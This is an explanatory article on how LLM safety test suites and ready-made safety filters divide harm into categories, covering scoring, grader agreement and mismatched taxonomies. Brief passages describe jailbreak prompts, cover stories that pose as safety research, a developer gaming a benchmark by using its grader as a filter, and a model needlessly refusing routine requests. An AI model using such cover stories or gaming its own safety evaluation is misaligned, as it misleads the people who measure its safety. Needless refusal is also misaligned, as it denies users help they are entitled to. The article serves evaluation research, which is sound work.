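# Harm categories in language model safety tests and how they differ from the categories of safety filters

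## Test suites, safety filters and harm categories

A safety test suite is a fixed set of prompts that researchers send to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether it gives unsafe responses. Most of the prompts ask for something the model should not provide, such as instructions for a bomb or encouragement to self-harm. A person or, often, a safety filter (a program that judges whether text is harmful) then decides which responses are unsafe. The suite and the filter each have a list of harm categories. Different people usually wrote the two lists for different purposes, and the lists often do not match.

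### How a suite produces a score

Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) introduced *SimpleSafetyTests*, a suite of 100 short English prompts, and ran it on 15 models. Each model answered every prompt twice, once with and once without an opening instruction to be careful, giving 3,000 responses. Three trained annotators labelled every response as unsafe or not. The unsafe rate, the share of responses that were unsafe, was 20% overall. Without the instruction, it ranged from 0% for Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 to 69% for Dolly v2. A rate of 0% means only that the model gave no unsafe responses to these 100 prompts.

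Larger suites work the same way with more machinery. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs standard tests for the AI industry. It has 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps confidential for official grading. The software sends a prompt to the system, collects the response, passes the pair to an automatic evaluator and stores the verdict. The score is then simple arithmetic:

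score = (number of unsafe responses ÷ number of all responses) × 100%

MLCommons converts that percentage into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparison with a reference system. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites these grades as evidence that several leading models perform well under ordinary use.

Some developers instead publish the share of responses that are safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a "safe completion rate", and Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate" for its Claude models.

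A model's unsafe rate depends heavily on the prompts. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, gave four recent models 538 Chinese questions and statements and found unsafe rates between 0.93% and 3.35%. On 8,877 altered versions meant to get past the models' safety training, the rates rose to between 11.68% and 30.05%. The rate also depends on who or what did the labelling.

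### The three things a filter can judge

Early safety filters came from the moderation of online comments. Google's Perspective API, for example, scores text for insults, threats and general toxicity. Many newer filters are guard models, which are language models trained specifically for this work. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential example from Meta. The model takes a conversation and a list of forbidden kinds of content, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories that the text violates.

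A filter can receive the prompt alone, the response alone, or both, and its verdict can depend on which it receives. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks a safe question, how to buy a tiger in America, and the model gives an unsafe answer, suggesting that the user steal one from a zoo. Safety tests far more often produce the opposite case, in which the request is plainly harmful and the model declines it or talks the user out of it.

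The prompt alone is nearly useless for grading a model's response. Vidgen and colleagues used GPT-4 with a short instruction to classify each prompt in their suite as safe or unsafe, and it labelled all 100 unsafe. Those labels were correct for the prompts, but using them to grade responses would have given every model an unsafe rate of 100%, including Llama 2, which had produced no unsafe responses.

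Grading the response alone is better but leaves out context that can change the verdict. One prompt in the suite asks whether the user should start a Ponzi scheme. "Yes, and the sooner the better" is an unsafe answer to that, but a good answer to someone asking whether to see a dentist. Graders therefore generally judge the response in the context of the prompt. AILuminate's human annotators are instructed to "Evaluate the responses, not the prompts", with the prompt supplied for context and to show what the user intended.

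A safe response also need not be a refusal, and some refusals are bad responses. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which is a routine way to stop a computer program. A model that explains the command does no harm, and neither does one that says it cannot help with violence, but the refusal fails the user. An unsafe rate counts both responses the same way. For this reason, Rao and colleagues built their filter to detect refusals as a separate task, and OpenAI and Anthropic measure needless refusals separately.

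### Screening traffic and grading tests

Most safety filters are built to screen traffic in a product. They check the model's inputs or outputs and stop or flag whatever they classify as harmful. Microsoft applies content filters by default to the OpenAI language models it hosts for customers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* points developers to the company's free moderation filter for the same purpose. Screening can work well. When Rao and colleagues put the WildGuard filter in front of a chat model, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's safety training) fell from 79.8% to 2.4%.

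A filter used for grading reads the responses after a test, and its verdicts go into a score. Unlike a filter in live use, it doesn't block anything, and no user is waiting for an answer.

When a screening filter flags something harmless, a user loses a legitimate answer, whereas the same mistake by a grading filter gives a model a worse score than it earned. Anthropic accepted some mistaken blocking with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, saying that its filters would continue to block some benign uses as a margin of safety. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the AILuminate evaluator to let as few unsafe responses through as possible, and they accept that it wrongly marks many safe ones as a result. A product with a filter like that would probably annoy its users quite a lot, and Vidgen and colleagues warn that their grading results do not necessarily carry over to live moderation. Conversely,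 a filter that suits a product may grade responses poorly.

Filters and graders should also be kept separate because a developer could otherwise get a perfect score by using the benchmark's own grader as its filter. The filter would block everything the grader would mark as unsafe, and anything harmful that the grader misses would not lower the score. MLCommons keeps the exact make-up of its evaluator secret for this reason. OpenAI deals with a related problem by running its safety tests on the model without the product's outer safeguards, so that the score measures the model's own behaviour.

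### Why filters do the grading

Human judgement is still the standard, but it is slow. Vidgen and colleagues call hand-labelling "labour-intensive and expensive", and their suite is tiny. Three annotators reading 3,000 responses make 9,000 judgements. Doing the same for AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts would take 36,000 judgements per system, and again for every new version. Annotators also need training, and the material is unpleasant to read. *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, a 2026 paper on safety training, gives the usual academic reasons for using a model as judge: cost, scale, consistency and universities' small annotation budgets.

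The common compromise is to have a model label everything and people check a sample. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 responses, 5% of the total, to check GPT-4o's verdicts. Their agreement with the model was 0.64 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent, but the annotators and the model still disagreed on a fair number of responses.

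Human annotators sometimes disagree too. On the blunt prompts of SimpleSafetyTests, all three annotators gave the same label 92% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.83. On the test set that Rao and colleagues built, which includes disguised requests, kappa was only 0.50 for whether a response was harmful. A filter that disagrees with the human label on a borderline response is therefore not always clearly wrong.

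Two graders can also rate nearly the same percentage of responses safe while disagreeing about which ones are unsafe. In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), a person, Llama Guard and Claude each judged the same blind sample of responses to one type of jailbreak. Among the responses from models without the paper's added protection, the person rated 68% safe, Llama Guard 63% and Claude 70%. These totals alone don't show how often the three agreed on individual responses.

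### Sensitivity and specificity

Measuring that kind of disagreement takes two numbers, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, which many papers call "recall", is the share of unsafe items that a filter flags, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe items it doesn't flag. Specificity is the share of safe items that the filter leaves unflagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe items it flags. Human labels determine which items count as safe or unsafe.

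Take 100 responses, of which people have labelled 20 unsafe and 80 safe, and an invented filter with these results:

| Human label | Filter flags it | Filter does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Safe | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

The filter's sensitivity is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its specificity is 76 out of 80, or 95%. It flags 19% of responses as unsafe, close to the true 20%, because its five misses and four false alarms nearly cancel out. But it still misses a quarter of the unsafe responses. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, since a filter that never flagged anything would be right on 80 of these 100 responses but worthless as a grader.

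For this reason Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, plots the two numbers separately when it compares safety filters. In practice, a better result on one tends to come with a worse result on the other. None of the seven automated judges that Yang and colleagues tested on altered prompts, for example, had both the best sensitivity and the fewest false alarms.

If all five missed responses in the table were about scams, and the set contained no other unsafe responses about scams, the filter's sensitivity on scams would be zero, even though its overall sensitivity would still be 75%.

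### When the categories do not match

A harm taxonomy lists kinds of harm and defines each one. A harm area is one division of a test suite's taxonomy, and a filter category is one division of a filter's. Names for these divisions vary, and MLCommons uses the term "hazard categories" because it uses "hazard" to mean a possible source of harm rather than the harm itself.

A filter needs guidelines for applying its categories as well as a list of their names. Inan and colleagues pair each category with guidelines on which text is acceptable and which is not. AILuminate's standard does the same. For example, it allows a response to describe a violent crime, but not to enable, encourage or endorse one. Many filters come with both the categories and the guidelines already fixed, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls these filters "prebaked". As Inan and colleagues point out, there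 is no standard taxonomy for developers to adopt, so each developer more or less writes its own.

A test can avoid this mismatch by using the same list of harm categories for its prompts and its judge. The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) does this in a test it documents as *OpenAI Moderation*, after OpenAI's filter. The prompts are sorted by that filter's categories, and the judge uses the same taxonomy. However, the test then covers only the harms on that list. A researcher who starts with a test suite and later picks a ready-made filter has no guarantee that the categories will match.

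SimpleSafetyTests has 20 prompts on scams and fraud, including one for a spear phishing email, a fraudulent message tailored to a particular victim. A convincing one is polite and businesslike, with no slurs, threats or sexual content. A filter that has categories for hate, sex, violence and self-harm but none for fraud will most likely pass it as safe. If that filter is used to score the test, a model that writes such emails on request can get the same score on scams as a model that refuses every time.

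In January 2024, Vidgen and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation filter on the model responses from their test. The filter had no category for scams, and it flagged 4% of the unsafe responses in that area. Annotators had marked 13 of 20 scam responses (65%) from Mistral 7B, a small open model, as unsafe when it ran without the instruction to be careful. At a 4% detection rate, the filter would be expected to flag about 0.5 of those 13 responses. The missing category may not fully explain the low rate, since the filter also did very badly on physical harm, for which it did have a category.

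The OpenAI filter in that test is now almost three years old, but the same gap is easy to find in current products. Microsoft's content filter in 2026 sorts harmful text into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each by severity. Customers can set the severity at which the filter reacts or switch a category off, but they can't use these settings to make it check for fraud.

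## How safety test suites divide harm

SimpleSafetyTests splits its 100 prompts evenly among five harm areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal and highly regulated items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. Other suites have seven, twelve or more than 300 categories and set different boundaries between them, so results for "physical harm" from two suites can cover rather different things.

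### The five areas of SimpleSafetyTests

Vidgen and colleagues chose the five areas based on how severe the harm is, how common it is, and how well earlier research had documented its effects. They drew on academic work about online harm and AI safety, the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere (another AI developer), and reference lists from bodies that work on online safety, such as the World Economic Forum's typology of online harms. They also wanted requests that a model should refuse in nearly every application, with narrow exceptions such as teaching people about misuse.

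That last condition probably explains most of the suite's gaps. The suite has no area for hate speech, adult sexual content, privacy or medical advice, where the right answer often depends on the product and the user. It also has none for chemical or biological weapons. That gap is harder to explain if severity was a criterion, though such requests are presumably rare. Vidgen and colleagues don't present the suite as comprehensive, and they suggest adding harm areas later.

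One author wrote the prompts and the others revised them over several rounds. At least three people then checked each prompt independently. None of the prompts comes from an existing dataset or a real conversation, so the team could publish them without privacy or copyright problems. But real users may seldom ask for harmful things as bluntly as these prompts do.

Each area has ten questions and ten instructions. The questions ask for information or advice, mostly about doing something harmful but sometimes about hiding or justifying it, such as an excuse for self-inflicted injuries. The instructions order the model to tell the user something or write something. On average, models gave unsafe responses to 23% of the instructions and 18% of the questions. The questions and instructions ask for different things, so this gap is weak evidence that phrasing matters. Testing the effect of phrasing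 would require the same request in both forms.

Across all models and settings, the unsafe rate ranged from 18% for the suicide area to 25% for scams. The area results for a single model are much less reliable, because one response out of 20 changes the rate by five percentage points. Falcon 40B, an open model, gave one unsafe response, so its rate was 5% for child abuse and 0% in every other area. Even a model with no unsafe responses in an area could have a true unsafe rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level, if the 20 prompts were a random sample of blunt requests in that area.

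### Where one area stops and the next begins

Vidgen and colleagues name the harm areas and give sample prompts but don't define them, so readers have to infer some of the boundaries. A request for bomb-making instructions falls under physical harm, while asking where to buy a black-market gun falls under illegal items, along with a question about finding a drug dealer. The distinction seems to be between hurting people and obtaining forbidden goods. Either weapons prompt could reasonably have gone in the other area, since a homemade bomb is also an illegal item and someone looking for a black-market gun may well want to hurt somebody.

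Eating disorders share a category with suicide and self-harm. This makes sense because in all three cases the person at risk is usually the user, who needs support as well as a refusal. However, a model could respond well to a suicidal message and still give dangerous advice about starving oneself, and a single rate for the category would hide the difference.

"Child abuse" is the easiest of the five names to misread. Both sample prompts that Vidgen and colleagues print for it concern sexual abuse, but the name would also cover beating or neglecting a child. It is therefore safer to read all 20 prompts before comparing this area with another suite's category for child sexual exploitation.

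### The twelve hazards of AILuminate

AILuminate comes with written definitions. Ghosh and colleagues set out 12 hazards in three groups:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property.
- Contextual hazards: sexual content, and specialised advice on medical, legal, financial or electoral matters.

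Most of the other crime categories follow the rule for violent crimes, which permits description but not help or encouragement. The rule for child sexual exploitation is stricter and also prohibits describing the abuse. A statement counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to damage a living person's reputation. A response that gives specialised advice without a disclaimer fails, even if the advice is good. Annotators don't check whether the advice is correct, so bad medical advice with a disclaimer can pass.

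The two suites also differ in how they treat useless answers. When a user wanted to make a bomb, Flan-T5, a small Google model, said little more than to mix some chemicals. The SimpleSafetyTests annotators did not label the response unsafe, because it gave no real help. AILuminate's annotators also accept vague common knowledge, but only if the user has shown no malicious intent, so they could fail the same reply.

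Nonviolent crimes is by far the broadest of AILuminate's 12 hazards. It covers fraud, scams, money laundering, theft, arson, drug offences, illegal gun-making, hacking, threats and labour trafficking, including most of what SimpleSafetyTests divides between scams and illegal items. This grouping affects how much fraud counts towards the overall score. A model that helped with every fraud and refused everything else would have an unsafe rate of 20% on SimpleSafetyTests, because scams make up a fifth of the prompts. AILuminate's official test has 1,000 prompts per hazard, and its standard lists financial crime as one of six kinds of nonviolent crime. If the prompts cover the six evenly, about 167 of the 12,000 concern financial crime, and the same model would have an unsafe rate of about 1.4%.

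Neither weighting is obviously right. Using an equal number of prompts per category gives every category the same weight, regardless of how much harm it covers. AILuminate, for example, gives defamation as much weight as all nonviolent crime combined.

Contextual hazards are meant to cover content that is harmful in one product and fine in another. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of sexual content, which some services offer on purpose and a service for children must not produce. Someone applying the standard can leave such a category out, but the official benchmark requires running all the prompts. MLCommons explains in its Q&A page, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, that it calibrated the scoring to the entire set.

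The format of a test also limits its categories. AILuminate evaluates single responses to single prompts, so MLCommons left out hazards that only appear over a longer exchange or repeated use. MLCommons gives bias as an example. One reply to a job applicant rarely reveals that a model treats women worse than men.

The list has been fairly stable. In 2024, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* described 13 hazard categories, of which only 7 had tests. Version 1.0 adopted the current 12. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), version 1.1 followed in February 2025 and added French. MLCommons still calls the safety benchmark v1.0 on its main benchmark page but v1.1 in its questions and answers, and both pages list 12 hazards. A separate draft benchmark for jailbreaks, numbered v0.5, uses the same taxonomy.

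### Categories taken from laws and company policies

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) object in *AIR-BENCH 2024* that most suites take their categories from earlier papers, intuition or common sense. They extracted risks by hand from 8 government regulations from the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies from 9 AI companies. Their taxonomy divides 4 broad groups into 16 categories, then into 45 narrower categories, and then into 314 specific risks. The AIR-BENCH suite has 5,694 prompts.

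Some of these risks are tested with prompts very unlike the requests in SimpleSafetyTests. In one harmless-sounding prompt, the model plays a bank assistant and has to decide whether a named applicant with a given income and credit score should get a loan. The risk is automated decision-making, which appears in the regulations of all three jurisdictions. Most of the models tested gave a decision without warning against using it in real life.

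Zeng and colleagues then checked how many of their 45 mid-level categories three other suites covered. HarmBench, which has seven categories, covered 12. HEx-PHI, which has 11, covered 23. SALAD-Bench, which merges eight older benchmarks, covered 32. None of the three covered automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity or discrimination against protected groups. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since any suite will fall short when measured against somebody else's list, and HarmBench concentrates on catastrophic risks. The gaps still matter to a company that has to answer to a regulator.

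Regulations also change. In 2025, the year after AIR-Bench, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) builds part of its taxonomy around the Code. It tests safety filters instead of chat models, but it also needs harmful prompts sorted by category.

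Waibl and colleagues adopted three of the code's four systemic risks as categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offences, and harmful manipulation. They left out the fourth, loss of control over AI systems, because they considered it irrelevant to a test of filters. The other eight categories are harm to minors, hate speech, illegal activities, integrity and quality, physical harm, privacy, self-harm, and sexual content. They drew these eight from a review of existing taxonomies, including those of AILuminate, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another suite that tests whether models refuse unsafe requests.

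Waibl and colleagues reviewed many existing lists of harms but adopted none of them. They found some too detailed for their purpose, with more than 50 categories, and others incomplete. Some were uneven, with several categories for cyber attacks but only one for assault, drug offences and harassment together. Most were also used to train models, whereas they wanted a list for evaluation.

These complaints are fair, but the new list is also odd in places. It puts fraud and phishing under harmful manipulation, together with misinformation and emotional abuse, but puts money laundering under illegal activities, which Waibl and colleagues define partly as whatever the other categories don't cover. The integrity and quality category, which includes plagiarism and spam, has 100 prompts, as many as CBRN.

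The table below shows where six kinds of request would fall under three of the taxonomies, going by their definitions and sample prompts. Where two categories fit, it gives both.

| Request | SimpleSafetyTests | AILuminate | BELLS-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bomb | Physical harm | Indiscriminate weapons or violent crimes | Physical harm |
| Buying an illegal gun | Illegal items | Nonviolent crimes | Physical harm or illegal activities |
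| Writing a phishing email | Scams and fraud | Nonviolent crimes | Harmful manipulation |
| Encouraging an eating disorder | Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm |
| Beating a child | Child abuse | Violent crimes | Harm to minors |
| Sexually abusing a child | Child abuse | Child sexual exploitation | Harm to minors |

Only the eating-disorder row is much the same in every column. The pipe bomb is hard to classify because AILuminate's weapons category covers "high-yield" explosives, with cluster munitions as the example, and a pipe bomb is presumably not high-yield.

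### Law or judgement

Developers who base a suite on legal documents don't have to defend their own moral views, because any risk that a regulation names goes on the list. But the list then includes whatever legislators and company lawyers wrote down, and countries disagree about what belongs on it. A suite based on judgement can stick to requests that almost everybody would want a model to refuse, as SimpleSafetyTests does, but it will be short.

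AILuminate falls in between. The AI Alliance, a consortium of companies and research institutions, describes AILuminate's taxonomy as focused on activities that are usually illegal in most jurisdictions. That is true of fraud and trafficking, but less so of adult pornography or financial advice that lacks a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues describe the physical and nonphysical hazards as a minimum for all regions, and they expect some developers to be stricter.

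### Fine or coarse categories

Fine categories can show exactly where a model fails and allow more specific grading. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the responses with separate instructions for each of the 314 risks. Its agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.86, compared with 0.69 in an earlier study that used one set of instructions for everything. The two studies used different prompts and responses, so the finer instructions may not account for all of the improvement.

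Dividing harm into many categories leaves few prompts for each. AIR-Bench has about 18 per risk, and roughly two thirds of those are rewordings of the rest, either in an uncommon dialect or with an appeal to some authority. That leaves about six distinct requests per risk, too few to learn much about a model's behavior on any one of them. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per hazard, so a model with no unsafe responses would have a true unsafe rate below about 0.3%, under the same assumptions that gave 14% for SimpleSafetyTests. Writing 1,000 prompts by hand for each of 314 risks would be impractical, and grading the responses would be a large job even if automated.

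Broad categories give more stable scores, but those scores are less informative. A poor AILuminate grade for nonviolent crimes could come from responses about fraud, drugs or hacking, and a developer would have to go through the practice prompts to find out which.

Suites can also divide their prompts by something other than harm. Within each hazard, AILuminate has prompts written as if by naive users, who ask directly for what they want, and by knowledgeable users, who have some idea of how safety training works and offer a cover story, such as being AI safety researchers. A model could refuse all the naive prompts and still comply with the knowledgeable ones, and a hazard grade alone wouldn't show this.

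### One label or several

Many harmful requests fit more than one category, though fewer do when the categories are coarse. For example, a phishing email that steals passwords is both a fraud and a step towards breaking into somebody's account. AILuminate counts both as nonviolent crimes. BELLS-O puts phishing under harmful manipulation and unauthorised access under cyber, so whoever labels the email has to choose between them.

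AILuminate allows only one hazard per prompt. MLCommons assumes in its calculations that an unsafe response belongs to the same hazard as its prompt. Ghosh and colleagues, however, ask annotators to mark a response as unacceptable if it breaks the rules for any hazard, and annotators don't have to decide which.

Suppose a prompt in the privacy set asks for someone's home address, and the model withholds the address but insults the person's religion. The response counts against the model's privacy grade, even though it revealed nothing private. A hazard grade therefore measures how often a model responds unsafely to prompts about that hazard. This is usually close to how often the model produces that kind of harm, but the two rates can differ. Giving each response several labels would show the difference, but it would also take more work and lead to more disagreement among annotators, and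 the counts for the separate hazards would no longer add up to the total.

### Severity

SimpleSafetyTests and AILuminate classify each response as either unsafe or not, so a rude remark about a religion and a workable recipe for nerve gas each count as one unsafe response. AIR-Bench gives a response 0 for detailed help with the risky activity, 0.5 if it is ambiguous, and 1 for a refusal. These scores measure how far the model complied with the request, but not how much damage the answer could do.

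A better scale probably has to come from people who know the particular harm. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* reports that the organization hired Brainstorm Solutions, a company that grew out of a Stanford psychiatry lab, for one such project. The team sorted prompts by level of suicidal ideation, meaning how strongly the user's words point to a wish to self-harm, so that annotators can take the user's state into account when judging a response. An answer about medicine doses might be harmless for a curious student but dangerous for someone who has just described a plan to self-harm. MLCommons said it would add these levels to a later release.

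### Writing test material about child abuse

Testing whether a model will help someone abuse a child requires prompts that ask for such help. Waibl and colleagues wrote 30 of the 100 prompts by hand for every category in BELLS-O except harm to minors, which they excluded from this step "on ethical grounds", without further explanation.

The category still needed 100 prompts. Existing datasets supplied some, but fewer than planned, and a language model wrote the rest. These datasets usually supplied 40 prompts per category, so the model must have written at least 60. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened its output, and people made the final selection. The authors' decision meant they didn't have to write these prompts themselves, but two of them still read and approved every prompt in the set. The decision may also have made the category less varied, since most of its prompts come from one model, although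 a second model paraphrased them to remove traces of the first one's style.

Responses are more sensitive than prompts because they may contain the harmful material itself. BELLS-O's machine-written responses include some for harm to minors. Waibl and colleagues print a sample response for most categories but withhold the one for this category, and people have to apply for access to the full datasets.

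Other suites include prompts about child abuse. Vidgen and colleagues wrote all 20 of theirs by hand and published them with the rest of the suite, but they release the models' responses only on request. MLCommons bought prompts on child sexual exploitation from outside suppliers, as it did for every other hazard. It acknowledges that an online test sends these prompts to the servers of the company under test, and that it records the responses and passes them to its own evaluator. All of this material is text.

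These choices affect what the results mean. A low unsafe rate on child abuse could be based on 20 prompts by a few researchers, 1,000 from professional suppliers, or a set written mostly by a language model. Test material for child abuse is probably among the least comparable across test suites, even though people agree on this harm more than any other.

### Progress towards a common taxonomy

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found in *HELM Safety* that safety evaluations were "largely not standardized". They cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. In response, they ran 24 models on the same five benchmarks, including SimpleSafetyTests, and described the collection with six risk categories: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The prompts about suicide in SimpleSafetyTests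 do not clearly fit any of these categories.

Since then, the MLCommons taxonomy has become the closest thing to a standard. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) used its 12 hazards for 8,270 harmful prompts, each written in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. They say that several leading laboratories treat the taxonomy as a reference point and that some recent safety filters use it, but they find that many organisations still keep their own definitions.

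The common list has financial and institutional support. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme meant to turn benchmark results into a risk label that buyers can understand. Its backers include KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. MLCommons also contributes to ISO 42119, a series of international standards for testing AI. However, companies that back the programme don't have to use the 12 hazards in their own products, and Microsoft's content filter still has its four categories. BELLS-O, also from 2026, reviewed the list but departs from it too.

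Even a suite that adopts the list can change its definitions. AILuminate's weapons hazard includes high-yield explosives, but the definition that Abdelnasser and colleagues gave their annotators mentions only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their definition of specialised advice names medicine, law and finance as examples and leaves out elections. Both suites use the same category names, so a reader comparing their results would have to check the definitions to notice these differences.

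Tests that define a harm category in the same way can still use different prompts. MLCommons was concerned, when preparing its Hindi test, that its main suppliers relied on machine translation and had only a lay understanding of Indian culture. It therefore commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes, with help from social workers, journalists and psychologists.

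## How ready-made filters divide harm and reach a verdict

Ready-made safety filters usually divide harm into four to fourteen categories. Nearly all of them cover hate and sexual content, though the category names vary. Fewer cover help with fraud or drug dealing, and some of those that do gained the category only after 2023. The older lists come from the moderation of online comments, which helps explain their choice of categories.

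### Filters built for comments

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017, and publishers such as the New York Times used it to deal with abusive comments on their sites. Its main score is for toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

That definition suits a comment section, where the words themselves, such as an insult, hurt the person who reads them and a moderator can see them on the page. Inan and colleagues point out that chatbot users mostly ask for information and help, which the model provides. The harm often comes later, when somebody acts on the answer. The definition would not cover a polite and accurate guide to laundering money, because the guide would not drive anyone out of a discussion.

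Researchers used Perspective on language models anyway. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the filter, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They note that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. Most comments are short enough that this matters little, but a chatbot's introduction can easily fill 501 characters (about 80 words) before anything harmful appears.

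Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed, although their responses were the same.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. After that, nobody will be able to check an old score by running the filter again.

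### How the lists grew

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free online service that checks text and images, also started with categories that suit comments. Inan and colleagues listed 11 of them in 2023, all forms of hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content or violence. Only one, self-harm instructions, was mainly about advice. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a successor model that could detect additional kinds of harm.

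The current list, in OpenAI's *Moderation*, has 13 categories. The two additions are "illicit", for advice or instructions on committing illicit acts such as shoplifting, and "illicit/violent", for similar content that also refers to violence or to getting a weapon. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 27 October 2025 as the shutdown date for the older text-only models. Vidgen and colleagues tested a filter from that generation on SimpleSafetyTests, so nobody can now repeat their test exactly.

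OpenAI's filter performs worse on the new categories than on some of the old ones. In its information for developers, OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a filter catches more of the harmful texts and is right more often when it flags one. A perfect filter scores 1. OpenAI's filter scored 0.950 for sexual content, but 0.747 for illicit content and 0.725 for violent illicit content. It scored lower, at 0.637, for threatening harassment, an older category. These comparisons are rough because the measure also depends on how common each harm is in the test data.

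Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, did something similar with Bedrock Guardrails. Futurum Group's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock Show AWS Gets Generative AI* describes the product at launch, when it had categories for hate, insults, sexual content and violence. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* now lists a fifth, misconduct, which covers criminal activity and "harming, defrauding, or taking advantage of" people or institutions. Of the five hosted services discussed here (filters that run on the provider's own computers), only Bedrock Guardrails mentions fraud in its category definitions.

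The addition was needed because the AWS definition of violence covers only glorifying violence and threatening to inflict it. Bomb-making instructions in a neutral tone do neither, though they should count as misconduct. AWS also lists prompt attacks as a sixth category, but these are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, which is a method rather than a kind of harm.

Google's equivalent is "dangerous content", which Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* defines as content that promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services and activities. Model Armor is Google's hosted filter for businesses. Customers can adjust how it treats dangerous content, hate speech, harassment and sexually explicit content, but they can't turn off its check for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists the same four adjustable categories for the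 filters on Gemini, Google's language model. ShieldGemma, a family of guard models that Google released for download in 2024, also has these four.

Azure AI Content Safety, the service that applies Microsoft's four categories, already had them in 2023, and Microsoft's *Harm categories*, last updated in November 2025, still lists them. Their names don't make clear everything they cover. For example, Microsoft puts weapons under violence, child grooming under sexual content and eating disorders under self-harm, and it includes bullying in three of the four categories.

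Llama Guard's list has changed the most. Meta built it for chatbots, so even the first version, from December 2023, had categories for weapons, drugs and criminal planning. The April 2024 version had 11 categories that followed the MLCommons taxonomy, according to Featherless AI's *meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B*. Llama Guard 3 has 14. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, these are the 13 hazards that MLCommons had at the time, plus misuse of a code interpreter, a tool that lets a chatbot run programs. Although the newest list has more categories, it is less specific about drugs, which had their own category in the first version but are part of nonviolent crimes in the MLCommons taxonomy.

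The table gives each filter's categories and whether it was still available in December 2026.

| Filter | Harm categories | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (Jigsaw) | Toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat, sexually explicit | Closes on 31 December 2026 |
| Moderation endpoint (OpenAI) | Harassment, threatening harassment, hate, threatening hate, illicit, violent illicit, self-harm, self-harm intent, self-harm instructions, sexual, sexual involving minors, violence, graphic violence | Offered; older text-only models shut down |
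| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | Hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm | Offered |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct | Offered |
| Model Armor (Google) | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit, dangerous content, CSAM | Offered |
| Llama Guard, first version (Meta) | Violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, criminal planning | Superseded by later versions |
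| Llama Guard 3 and 4 (Meta) | Violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections, code interpreter abuse | Offered for download |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Sexually explicit, dangerous content, harassment, hate speech | Offered for download |
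| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Violent, nonviolent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation, jailbreak (prompts only) | Offered for download |

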